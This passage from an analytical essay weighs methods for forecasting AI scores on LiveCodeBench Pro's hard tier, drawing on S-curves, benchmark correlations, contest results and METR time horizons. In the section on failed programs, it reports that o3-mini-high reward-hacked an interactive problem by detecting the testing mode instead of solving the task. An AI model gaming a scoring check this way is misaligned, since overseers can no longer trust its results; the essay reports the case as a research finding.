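| SWE-bench Verified | 0.10 | 4.2-fold | 23% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 19-fold | 57% |

The SWE-bench row gives 23% instead of 28% because ECI rose slightly faster than 14 points a year between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. The larger differences between rows come entirely from the slope.

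LiveCodeBench Pro is not among the index's 59 benchmarks, so Epoch AI has no estimate of its slope. A forecaster has to use the slope of another test or derive one from the problems' ratings. If all the hard problems had the same rating, a model would need to gain about 300 Elo points in a year to multiply its odds of solving one by 5.55. Because the ratings vary, it would need to gain more.

Even with a known slope, individual models do not lie exactly on the curve. In Epoch AI's published data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 nano, at particular settings, both had an ECI of 139.2 but scored 3% and 7% on FrontierMath. At the bottom of the curve, an error of a few percentage points can make a forecast wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI also publishes the expected score at each ECI with a 90% band, but the band covers only that expected score, and Epoch AI warns that individual models may fall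 outside it.

### Whether the curves hold for later models

An S-curve fitted to past models predicts future scores poorly if new training methods shift the curve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, checked for such shifts in thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Their curves relate scores to the computing power used in a model's initial training, not to dates.

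Models that start from the same base can end up with very different scores, depending on how developers train them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what score a given amount of computing power makes attainable, so they fitted a curve that 98% of the models should fall below:

attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz).

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the computing power, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve and y₀ + L is its ceiling. The data determine both levels, and the ceiling may be below 100%.

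They divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to each period and tested it on models from the next. If the curve had not moved, about 98% of the newer models would also fall below it. The actual share was within two percentage points of 98% on four of six benchmarks. These four test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning.

The main exception was level 5 of MATH, where more of the newer models than expected scored above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the score attainable by a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Between the earliest and latest models in their data, that score rose from 3% to 94% on level 5 of MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Level 5 of MATH consists of hard contest problems, so it is probably the closest of the six benchmarks to LiveCodeBench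 Pro. The stability of the other curves therefore only weakly supports a forecast about algorithmic problems.

The test was also fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only where their ranges of computing power overlapped, so the curves never had to extrapolate. A forecaster who uses an S-curve to predict the scores of more powerful models does have to extrapolate.

Zhang and colleagues also used the logit scale to check for contamination. If scores on two tests both follow S-curves in computing power, their logits should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. They predicted each model's logit on the 2025 AIME from its logit on MATH-500, a smaller set of MATH problems, and then checked whether models released after that exam scored higher than the line predicted. Only these later models could be contaminated with the exam, although any model in the sample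 could be contaminated with MATH-500.

In a sample of 90 results, the later models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of contamination, though they cannot rule out a modest effect. Even a significant difference would not have proved contamination, since newer models might simply have improved more on the AIME than on MATH-500.

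### Where the ceiling is

Fitting a logistic curve requires knowing the highest attainable score. In the basic formula, a sufficiently capable model scores 100%, but some benchmarks contain faulty problems that even a perfect solver would get wrong. Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the problems in the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4. For the index, Epoch AI rescales scores on that version so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. It makes a similar correction at the bottom of the scale for multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some points.

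The correction can be large. The AI co-mathematician's 48% on the original Tier 4 would count as 80%, raising its odds from 0.92 to 4. A forecaster who didn't know about the errors would have expected the score to rise much further, although it was already close to its limit.

The problem is worse when a forecaster fits an S-curve to capability itself, which has no natural maximum. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. They estimated the ceiling from the data and found that the curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their S-curve fitted the horizons more closely than METR's exponential did, but they note that the two fits are not directly comparable, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon.

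Ge and colleagues also modelled capability as the product of two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for the reasoning that developers added later. This put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, a year after the single curve's inflection point. Early data on an S-curve are a poor guide to where it will level off. Ge and colleagues do not claim to make a rigorous forecast, and present the result as a sign of how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are.

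Their own curve has the same fragility. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the next model released departed from that curve. The post accepts that every exponential trend must flatten eventually, but argues that this is no reason to expect it to flatten at the moment when somebody analyses it. The objection applies to anyone who uses an S-curve to argue that the models themselves are about to stop improving, but not to an S-curve for a benchmark score, whose ceiling comes from the scoring rule.

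### Fitting a curve to scores near zero

An S-curve forecast also needs scores that are clearly above zero. The odds at 0% are zero, and they stay zero however often they are multiplied by 5.55. Epoch AI avoids this by treating any score below 0.1% as 0.1%, which lets the program run but is an arbitrary starting point for a forecast. Starting from 0.1%, the growth rate in the worked example gives about 0.6% after a year. On LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier, the best score reached 7% within months, although perhaps not on the same problems.

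Low scores on a very hard test also carry little information about a model's capability, because models across a wide range of capability are expected to score close to zero. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A result of one in fifteen, about 7%, would not count towards those four.

For the same reason, the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says the fit probably overestimates it, because most of the available scores come from the flat bottom of the curve. A forecast based on an overestimate would be too low even if it predicted the rise in capability correctly. Using a single scale could also make the forecast wrong, because models may be better or worse at algorithmic problems than their overall capability suggests.

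Even if all these assumptions hold, the small number of hard problems makes the forecast imprecise. Solving one problem in fifteen gives a confidence interval of 0.2% to 32% for the success rate. If the odds of success grow 5.55-fold in a year, the forecast for the end of that year ranges from about 1% to 72%.

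## The case for judging hard algorithmic problems separately

Forecasters who use the doubling trend or the S-curve assume that progress on other tests is evidence about LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier. A forecaster can instead reject that assumption and ask what it takes to solve a hard problem.

Standard techniques are enough for many contest problems, and a model can raise its score on those by learning more techniques and making fewer mistakes. A hard problem also needs an idea that no standard technique supplies. A model that misses the idea gets no credit, however good its code is, because LiveCodeBench Pro gives no partial marks. On this view, a model could improve for years at mathematics and software repair while its score on hard problems stayed at zero, and forecasters could not tell from its other scores when that was about to change.

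The main evidence for this view comes from the June 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues that introduced the benchmark. They checked reports that language models had overtaken elite human programmers and concluded that the models' high scores came largely from accurate coding and tool use, not from better reasoning.

### What kinds of problem the models could solve

The team included medallists from international programming contests, who labelled the problems by hand. Codeforces has its own labels, but any user with an accepted solution, even a copied one, can edit them, and some users add wrong labels on purpose. For the team's labels, one expert labelled each problem and at least one other checked the result. The experts also sorted the problems by what makes them easier.

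A knowledge-heavy problem is much easier for someone who knows the right technique. In one example, the solver gets two strings of 0s and 1s and must find the fewest digits to flip so that the shorter string appears inside the longer one. Comparing the strings at every position is too slow for a million digits, but a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, can count the mismatches at all positions at once.

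Logic-heavy problems require a long series of careful steps. One example asks for the number of ways to split at most 200 numbers into groups so that the groups' ranges (largest number minus smallest) add up to no more than a given limit. Observation-heavy problems have short solutions once the solver has noticed something. One example is the Colouring Game, whose twenty-line solution depends on noticing that a table of values repeats.

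Zheng and colleagues tested twenty models without tools, and all of them scored 0% on the hard tier. On the medium tier, o4-mini-high scored 53.5%, far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 25.4% and o3-mini at 16.9%. Ten models scored 0% on the medium tier too.

The researchers then calculated separate ratings for each category of problem. Most models did well on knowledge-heavy categories, such as graphs and segment trees, and on logic-heavy ones, such as combinatorics and dynamic programming (solving a large problem using stored answers to smaller ones). o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level, one of the top ranks on Codeforces, only in combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming.

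Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on observation-heavy categories such as game theory. Every model except o4-mini-high was also below 1500 on case work, which requires identifying and handling many special cases. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to memorization, since training data contains the code for a segment tree word for word but can't contain a new insight.

This pattern fits the argument about missing ideas, but it doesn't explain the zeros on the hard tier. The problems in the models' best categories were harder on average. Dynamic-programming problems, for example, had a mean rating of 2431, compared with 1708 for greedy problems (where the solver takes the best available option at each step) and 1578 for ad hoc ones. The models must therefore have lost many points on easy and medium problems because they were weak at observation.

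### What went wrong in the failed programs

To find out why models failed, the experts went line by line through 125 rejected programs from o3-mini and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings. For each program they recorded the judge's verdict and whether the main fault was in the idea or in the code.

o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the humans did, and 25 fewer errors in turning an algorithm into code. Only the humans made mistakes in setting up variables or in the format of input and output. Zheng and colleagues conclude that conceptual errors dominate the model's failures, and that writing code is its strength.

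The comparison covered 125 failures from each group, so a group with fewer coding errors will tend to have more errors of other kinds. The figures show that o3-mini and the humans failed for different reasons, but not that o3-mini had worse ideas overall. The experts also studied only one model in detail, although preliminary checks suggested that others made similar errors.

Some of o3-mini's failures came from the test conditions. Its programs failed the examples printed in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the humans' programs did. Human contestants can run a program on those examples before submitting it, but o3-mini could not run any code.

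Models had particular trouble with interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with a judging program instead of reading all its input at the start. o4-mini-high's rating on them was only about 1500. In one such problem, the program has to work out a hidden expression with at most 500 queries. A related model, o3-mini-high, wrote a program that checked whether the input contained the hidden expression, as it does in a testing mode, and otherwise printed a guess. Zheng and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. In another attempt, the model spent less than a minute and wrote a program that handled only the smallest case.

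### More attempts and longer reasoning

o4-mini at its medium setting solved no hard problems, even with the ten attempts that raised its rating so much. o4-mini-high also solved none, though it had only three attempts because each run through the problems cost about $200. Game theory, greedy problems and case work were among the five categories that improved most. A solver can often guess a rule in these categories without proving it, so extra attempts help.

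Zheng and colleagues also measured the effect of reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long working before it answers. They compared DeepSeek's V3 with R1, its reasoning counterpart, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning. R1's rating was almost 1,400 points higher than V3's on combinatorics and about 700 points higher on segment trees. R1's gain on game theory was among its smallest, and Claude did slightly worse there with reasoning than without. The researchers left open whether this kind of reasoning is inherently limited on such problems or would bring large gains once models passed some threshold.

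Models that did well in some contests sometimes did worse in later ones, even on the same website. o4-mini-high's rating fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900 in recent rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points to around 1400. Zheng and colleagues suggest that contest organisers may have started choosing problems that are hard for models, to discourage cheating, although the style of the contests may also have changed for other reasons.

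### Extrapolating from zero

The argument also has a statistical form. A series of zeros has no doubling time, and it barely constrains an S-curve. If a model has a chance p of solving each problem on a test, and its results on different problems are independent, the probability that it fails all n problems is

P(all fail) = (1 − p)^n.

A model that can solve 18% of hard problems will still fail every problem in a set of fifteen about one time in twenty. The next table compares two explanations for why two models, released a year apart, might both score zero on such a set. The last column assumes that the odds of success keep growing at the same rate for another year.

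| | First model's true success rate | Second model's | Chance that both score zero | Forecast for the third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0.1% | 0.1% | 97% | 0.1% |
| Rapid progress | 0.1% | 5% | 46% | 73% |

Two zeros are only about twice as likely under the first explanation as under the second, so they hardly help a forecaster choose between 0.1% and 73%. Zeros from twenty models add little, because most of those models were much weaker than the best one.

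Using a model's Elo rating avoids this problem. The rating also depends on the easier problems the model solves, so it can rise while the score on hard problems is still zero. The Elo formula then gives the model's chance of solving a hard problem. The next table includes a small model, with 30 billion parameters, from the report *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

| Model | Rating | Chance on a problem rated 3000 | Chance on a problem rated 3200 |
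|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1006 | 0.001% | 0.0003% |
| o4-mini-high | 2116 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2320 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| A hypothetical stronger model | 3000 | 50% | 24% |

o4-mini-high would have at least a 78% chance of solving none of forty hard-tier problems, all rated above 3000. Its overall rating is therefore enough to explain its score of 0%, without any special difficulty with hard problems. Nemotron-Cascade 2 also performed as predicted, solving 0.7% of hard problems from the first quarter of 2025 and none from the second.

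Models can also improve greatly without raising their hard-tier score. According to the formula, o4-mini-high is about 600 times as likely as GPT-4.1 mini to solve a problem rated 3000, yet both models scored 0.0%. A further gain of 900 rating points would raise the score from almost zero to about a quarter or a half.

But this calculation assumes that one rating describes a model's ability on every kind of problem. Zheng and colleagues found that models' ratings varied more between categories than humans' did. o4-mini-high was rated 2495 on segment trees, which implies a 5% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. Its rating on interactive problems was about 1500, which implies a 0.02% chance. A forecaster using the formula therefore still needs to know which kinds of problem are in the hard tier.

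### Contest results since the study

Zheng and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and earlier. On 4 September that year, 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025). OpenAI's system solved all twelve, while the best human team solved eleven.

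Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the system's first answer was correct on eleven problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. The system combined GPT-5 with an experimental reasoning model, neither trained specifically for the contest. The models could run code but had no internet access. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved.

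These results show that AI systems could solve at least some problems that defeated the best student teams, but not that the same systems would do well on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier. Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved ten of the twelve ICPC problems, enough for a gold medal, but almost none of the hard-tier problems. It had many more attempts at the ICPC problems, however, and solved only eight of the ten within 100 submissions.

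*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), an earlier test built from IOI and ICPC problems, found a similar gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high could reach medal-level totals despite low pass@1 scores. According to the paper, this was because the models had the knowledge to solve the problems but often failed to write a correct program in a single attempt.

Contestants at the IOI can earn points for partial solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024, narrowly missing a bronze medal, and reached gold-medal level a year later, behind only five of 330 human contestants. In August 2026, a system described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) scored 535.4 out of 600 on the new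 IOI problems, above the highest human score of 498.27.

In each of four rounds, the system wrote 200 candidate programs for each problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to write the next batch. It then wrote another 1,000 programs and submitted the ten that did best on tests it had made itself, which used up the 50 submissions the rules allow. The system kept to the contest's time limits, but it ran on up to 760 powerful processors, and the IOI did not supervise the run.

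Ficek and colleagues measured what each part of their method contributed, using a smaller model and the 2025 IOI problems:

| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 |
| After training on another model's worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With 50 submissions and feedback | 468 |

The two stages of training specifically for programming contests also raised this model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench Pro from 17.6% to 71.6%, although the researchers did not report its score on hard problems separately. This supports judging algorithmic tests separately, since a forecast based on general progress would have missed the rise. But it also suggests that ordinary training methods can teach much of the skill.

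Repeated attempts helped less on the 2025 ICPC problems, where a program earns nothing unless it passes every test. Ficek and colleagues' larger model solved an average of 9.0 problems after the first round and 9.6 after the second, then stopped improving. They suggest that a pass-or-fail result gives the model too little information to correct its mistakes. LiveCodeBench Pro also marks programs this way.

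The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Japan in July 2026, tested the weakness at observation more directly. The Decoder quotes the competitive programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, describing the algorithm division's problems as extremely thinking-heavy but relatively easy to implement. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that two of the five problems were not solved by any of the twelve human finalists.

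The system solved three of the problems quickly but had not solved the other two after two hours and several attempts. It solved one of them after about three hours and the last one later in the seven-hour contest. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. He also said OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of the contest's problems six months earlier.

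If Minaiev is right, a perfect score at the ICPC in September 2025 did not mean that OpenAI could solve AtCoder's hardest problems even four months later. A forecaster who treated the two contests as equivalent would have been too optimistic, but by July it would also have been wrong to take the early failures as a sign of a lasting barrier.

The best systems can therefore now solve problems that depend on an unusual idea, at least when they have hours of computing time and can try again. Running code before submitting it also removes the disadvantage that made o3-mini fail so many of the examples printed in the problem statements. It is less clear whether interactive problems and case work are still weak points, because a contest's total score combines all kinds of problem.

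Finding a solution at the first attempt is still difficult, as OpenAI's repeated attempts at the ICPC and AtCoder show. A system that wins contests could therefore have a much lower pass@1 score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier.

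## Whether scores on one kind of test predict scores on another

Forecasters who use mathematics and SWE-bench scores to predict results on LiveCodeBench Pro assume that progress on one test carries over to another. That assumption can mean three different things:

1. Models that are better at one test are also better at the other.
2. Scores on both tests improve at the same rate.
3. Scores on one test reveal when models will begin to solve problems on the other.

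Published data give good support to the claim that models that score higher on one kind of test also tend to score higher on another. They give only weak support to the claim that scores on the two tests improve at related rates, and almost no support to the claim that the trend on one test predicts when models will reach a given score on the other. Most studies compare different models instead of following two tests over time, so it is easy to mistake a strong correlation between tests for evidence about growth.

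### Reducing a table of scores to a few numbers

To study how tests are related, researchers arrange scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then look for a few numbers per model that reproduce most of the table. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 55% | 35% | 60% |
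| D | 45% | 45% | 60% |

The average scores are 50% in mathematics, 40% in coding and 60% in science. Model B is above these averages by 20, 20 and 10 points, and Model A is below them by the same amounts. If we give B the number 1 and A the number −1, we can multiply each number by the weights 20, 20 and 10 to get that model's differences from the averages. Models C and D get a 0, because neither is stronger overall. C is better at mathematics and D at coding, so we need a second number, with weights 5, −5 and 0, to tell them apart.

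A component is a set of weights together with the models' numbers on it. Principal component analysis chooses the first component to explain as much of the variation as possible, and the second to explain as much of the rest as possible. Variation here means the sum of squared differences from the averages, which is 1,900 in the example. The first component explains 1,800 of that, or 95%.

Even so, C scores 10 points higher than D in mathematics and 10 points lower in coding. The first component explains so much of the variation only because A and B are so far apart. The models that set the best scores at any one time are usually closer in strength, like C and D. A forecaster of best scores should therefore not rely too heavily on a high percentage of explained variation.

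Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 tests, covering 23% of the possible model-test pairs. They analysed four subsets in which every model had a score on every test, ranging from 42 models on four tests to six models on 13 tests. The first principal component explained between 78% and 90% of the variation, and the first two together explained at least 91%. But the subsets with many tests contain few models, and five components are always enough to describe all the differences among six models.

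In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI analyzed the data behind its capability index. The first principal component explained only about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Its weights are all positive, including those for mock AIME papers (0.28) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23), so models that are strong in contest mathematics tend to be strong in software repair too.

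Earlier researchers disagreed about how many components explain the variation in models' test scores. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Burnell and colleagues found three among 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found a single component that explained 85% of the variation. *ADELE technical blog*, a post on evaluating AI models, treats this conflict as a sign that studies of this kind do not meet the conditions for a reliable analysis, which include a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities.

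### Predicting a missing score

To choose the number of components, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores, predicted them using different numbers of components, and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. The error was lowest with two components and rose with more. They then removed the newest 17 models and predicted the rest of each one's scores from some of its own scores and those of older models. Two components again did best on the logit scale, but two and three differed little on raw percentages.

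Their predictor, BenchPress, converts percentages to logits and rescales each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then uses the formula

rescaled score = overall mean + model's offset + test's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

Each offset is the difference between the overall mean and the average for that model or test. The numbers u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ belong to the test. The program fits the models' numbers while holding the tests' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats.

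Suppose a model is 0.8 above the mean overall, but its u and v terms for a coding test add up to −0.3. The overall mean and the test's offset are about 0 after rescaling, so the prediction is 0.5 standard deviations above the test's average. If the test's logits have a mean of −0.4 (a score of 40%) and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted logit is 0.1 (a score of 52%).

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with BenchPress, the median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 10 points for guessing each test's average. A predicted range had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. An error of 4.6 points matters little for a score of 60%, but on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier it is roughly the difference between 2% and 7%.

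Scores on some pairs of mathematics tests are much more closely related. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on Beyond AIME from those on another mathematics test, BRUMO 2025, with a median error of 1.6 points. The correlation between the two was 0.99. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also describe scores on SWE-bench Verified as strongly correlated with those on the AIME and MATH-500.

They warn, however, that a high correlation may be based on very few models. GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web research, also have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had taken both. All five were leading models whose scores mostly reflected their overall strength, so almost any two tests would have appeared related.

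Forecasters usually want to predict the scores of models that do not exist yet. In their closest test of this, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models using only earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score per model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

This improvement is partly an artefact, because known scores counted as predictions with no error, and some models had fewer than 25 scores in total. The result for a single known score is the most relevant to forecasting scores on one test from scores on another, and its error is twice the headline figure.

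### From software repair to science questions

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared SWE-bench Verified directly with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The data are scores for 34 models from ten companies, released between June 2024 and March 2026, and most of the scores are the companies' own. The line that fits them best is

GPQA Diamond score = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified score + 46.4.

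The correlation, r, between scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond is 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The fitted line explains 52% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores, which is the square of r. For a model that resolves 80% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, the line predicts 87% on GPQA Diamond, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 71% to above the maximum score of 100%.

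Much of this uncertainty comes from differences between companies. Amin also fitted the line without one company's models and used it to predict their scores:

| Company | Average distance from the main line | Average error when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.5 points above | 7.3 points |
| OpenAI | 3.1 points above | 6.5 points |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 points above | 10.6 points |
| Anthropic | 6.9 points below | 12.4 points |

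The slopes differ even more. A one-point gain on SWE-bench Verified went with a gain of 1.15 points on GPQA Diamond for Google's models but only 0.23 for DeepSeek's, although each slope comes from at most ten models. A forecaster who fitted the line to one company's models could badly mispredict the scores of another's.

Models from the same company can also fall on opposite sides of the line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points below it, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points above it. The five best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other on that test but were spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench scores do not separate these five on GPQA Diamond, just as the first component's high share of the variation did not help to separate C from D in the invented example.

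According to a reader's notes, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a similar result for METR's time horizons. It predicted the horizons from one benchmark at a time, and the median benchmark explained 62% of the variation. No benchmark shared more than 13 models with METR's data, so this figure is also imprecise.

### Why scores rise together

Scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests require none of the same abilities, as long as newer models are better at both. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a company that raises this ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies work on each.

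The table of scores would look much the same under either explanation, but the forecasts differ. If the deep explanation is right, the causes of progress in mathematics and software repair should also improve algorithmic reasoning. If the contingent one is right, algorithmic scores will keep pace only while companies work on improving them. Ficek and colleagues got large gains from training a model for programming contests, which suggests that such work can matter a great deal.

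Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent explanation in its second component, which has agentic tests at one end and vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4 at the other. In agentic tests, a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude, while those with the lowest included GPT-5 and o4-mini. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and that this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was barely larger than one would expect from random data.

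Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found several Claude models at one end of their second component and GPT-5.4 at the other, but their tests divide differently from Epoch AI's. The coding tests BigCodeBench and MBPP+ are at the opposite end from the 2026 AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions. Agentic web search is at the same end as these competitions, whereas Epoch AI found agentic tests at the opposite end from advanced mathematics. Both analyses suggest that mathematics is partly separate from other skills, but they differ on which skills.

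### Growth rates in different fields

Two scores can be highly correlated and still rise at different rates. In the invented example, Model B scores 40 points higher than Model A in mathematics and 20 points higher in science, although one component describes both gains perfectly.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares growth in task lengths instead of scores. The data come from nine existing benchmarks for which METR could find or estimate how long the tasks take people. For most of them, METR used the formula

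chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h/t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and σ is the logistic function. The slope, β, sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR added a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests and used a separate method for self-driving.

| Field | Benchmarks or data | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
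| Science questions, contest mathematics, software tasks and contest programming | GPQA, MATH, mock AIME, METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | not comparable | about 20 months |

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Its regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes the trends in other fields as similar but the horizons as different. These findings are the best evidence that algorithmic reasoning improves at a rate comparable to mathematics and software. The match is loose, however, since a horizon that doubles every six months grows 4-fold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold.

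Several of the estimates are also rough. For the mock AIME, METR's researcher divided the exam's 180 minutes among its questions by assuming the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average for its own tasks. METR also warns that people may tend to create benchmarks in fields where progress is about to be fast.

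Even if time horizons grew equally on two tests, scores would not grow equally if the tests had different slopes, meaning that success fell more steeply with task length on one than on the other. If a model's horizon rises from 100 to 200 minutes, its chance of success on a 400-minute task goes from 23% to 35% with a slope of 0.6, and from 8% to 23% with a slope of 1.2. According to METR, LiveCodeBench's slope is much steeper than 0.6, probably because its hard problems are harder in ways besides taking longer. On such a test, scores on the hardest problems stay low for longer and then rise faster.

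### When the first problems fall

Time horizons in computer use grew about as fast as those in mathematics and software, but they were around two years behind. They were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which takes 21 to 27 months to close at four months per doubling. A forecaster could have estimated this delay only from results on computer use itself, so a shared growth rate is not enough to predict when AI will reach a given time horizon on another kind of test.

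If all models score 0% on a test, its correlation with any other test is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, which is zero. BenchPress cannot learn from these scores either, because there are no differences between models to fit. All models scored 0% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier when Zheng and colleagues first tested them.

An Elo rating based on easier problems from the same contests gives a better estimate of when models will reach the hard tier than a guess at the tier's difficulty on a common capability scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on that index, so if the guess is wrong by ten points, the predicted date will be wrong by almost nine months.

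It is also unclear whether fields with short time horizons will catch up. METR had very little data on these fields and says it does not know whether their horizons will grow faster than the others or stagnate.

### Is contest programming closer to mathematics or to software repair?

Some forecasters argue that contest programming has more in common with contest mathematics than with software repair. In both kinds of contest, the solver receives a short, complete problem and needs to find an idea that solves it. SWE-bench tasks depend much more on finding the right place to edit in a large project. If they are right, a forecaster should give the mathematics trend more weight than the SWE-bench trend when predicting LiveCodeBench Pro scores.

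An informal forum analysis of 27 benchmarks, *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, supports part of this argument. Its author grouped benchmarks on which the same models did well. One group included SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, GDPval and, surprisingly, chess puzzles. Another included Level 5 of MATH, the mock AIME, GPQA Diamond and a geography game. The author cautions that many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common. None of the groups described includes a contest-programming test, so the analysis separates mathematics from software repair but doesn't show where contest programming belongs.

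Scores in contest mathematics can also fail to predict scores in contest programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini tied for the best score on Epoch AI's mathematics composite in April 2025, but o4-mini-high solved more than twice as many of LiveCodeBench Pro's medium problems as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gap could come from o4-mini's reasoning setting.

A test's subject may not be a good guide to which other tests its scores correlate with. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all the tests in the same category as the one they wanted to predict, such as all the other mathematics tests, and found no significant change in the prediction error. Hiding the tests most strongly correlated with the target test did make the predictions worse. They also searched for the five tests that best predict all the others, and the five included a model's Codeforces rating but no contest-mathematics test. Contest programming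 results evidently help predict other abilities, although this doesn't show which abilities they are most closely related to.

Averaging the mathematics and SWE-bench trends does not avoid the problem, because averaging doubling times and averaging doubling rates are equally natural but give different forecasts. The SWE-bench Verified score doubled in about 12 months, while the latest mathematics scores, already near their ceiling, imply a doubling time of 60 months. The average doubling time is 36 months, which would raise a score of 6.7% to 8.4% in a year. The same trends amount to 1 and 0.2 doublings a year, and their average of 0.6 would raise the score to 10.1%.

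Giving mathematics more weight lowers a forecast based on these scores but raises one based on time horizons, because METR found that time horizons doubled about every three months on the mock AIME and every four months on its own software tasks. METR's data on the original LiveCodeBench are a more direct starting point, since that test consists of contest-programming problems.

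## Whether the pace of improvement stays constant

Every forecast of a LiveCodeBench Pro score requires a rate of improvement. This is a doubling time for a doubling trend, a yearly gain in capability for an S-curve, and the best model's yearly gain in points for a forecast based on Elo ratings. In all three cases, forecasters take the rate from past data, but those data contain more than one rate.

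### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for the coding test WeirdML V2. It took the logarithm of the time horizon because steady doubling then becomes a straight line.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The first is a straight line, which represents a constant pace. The second uses separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The third is a line that may bend once. The other five curve upwards, ranging from gently to steeply, and the steepest is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

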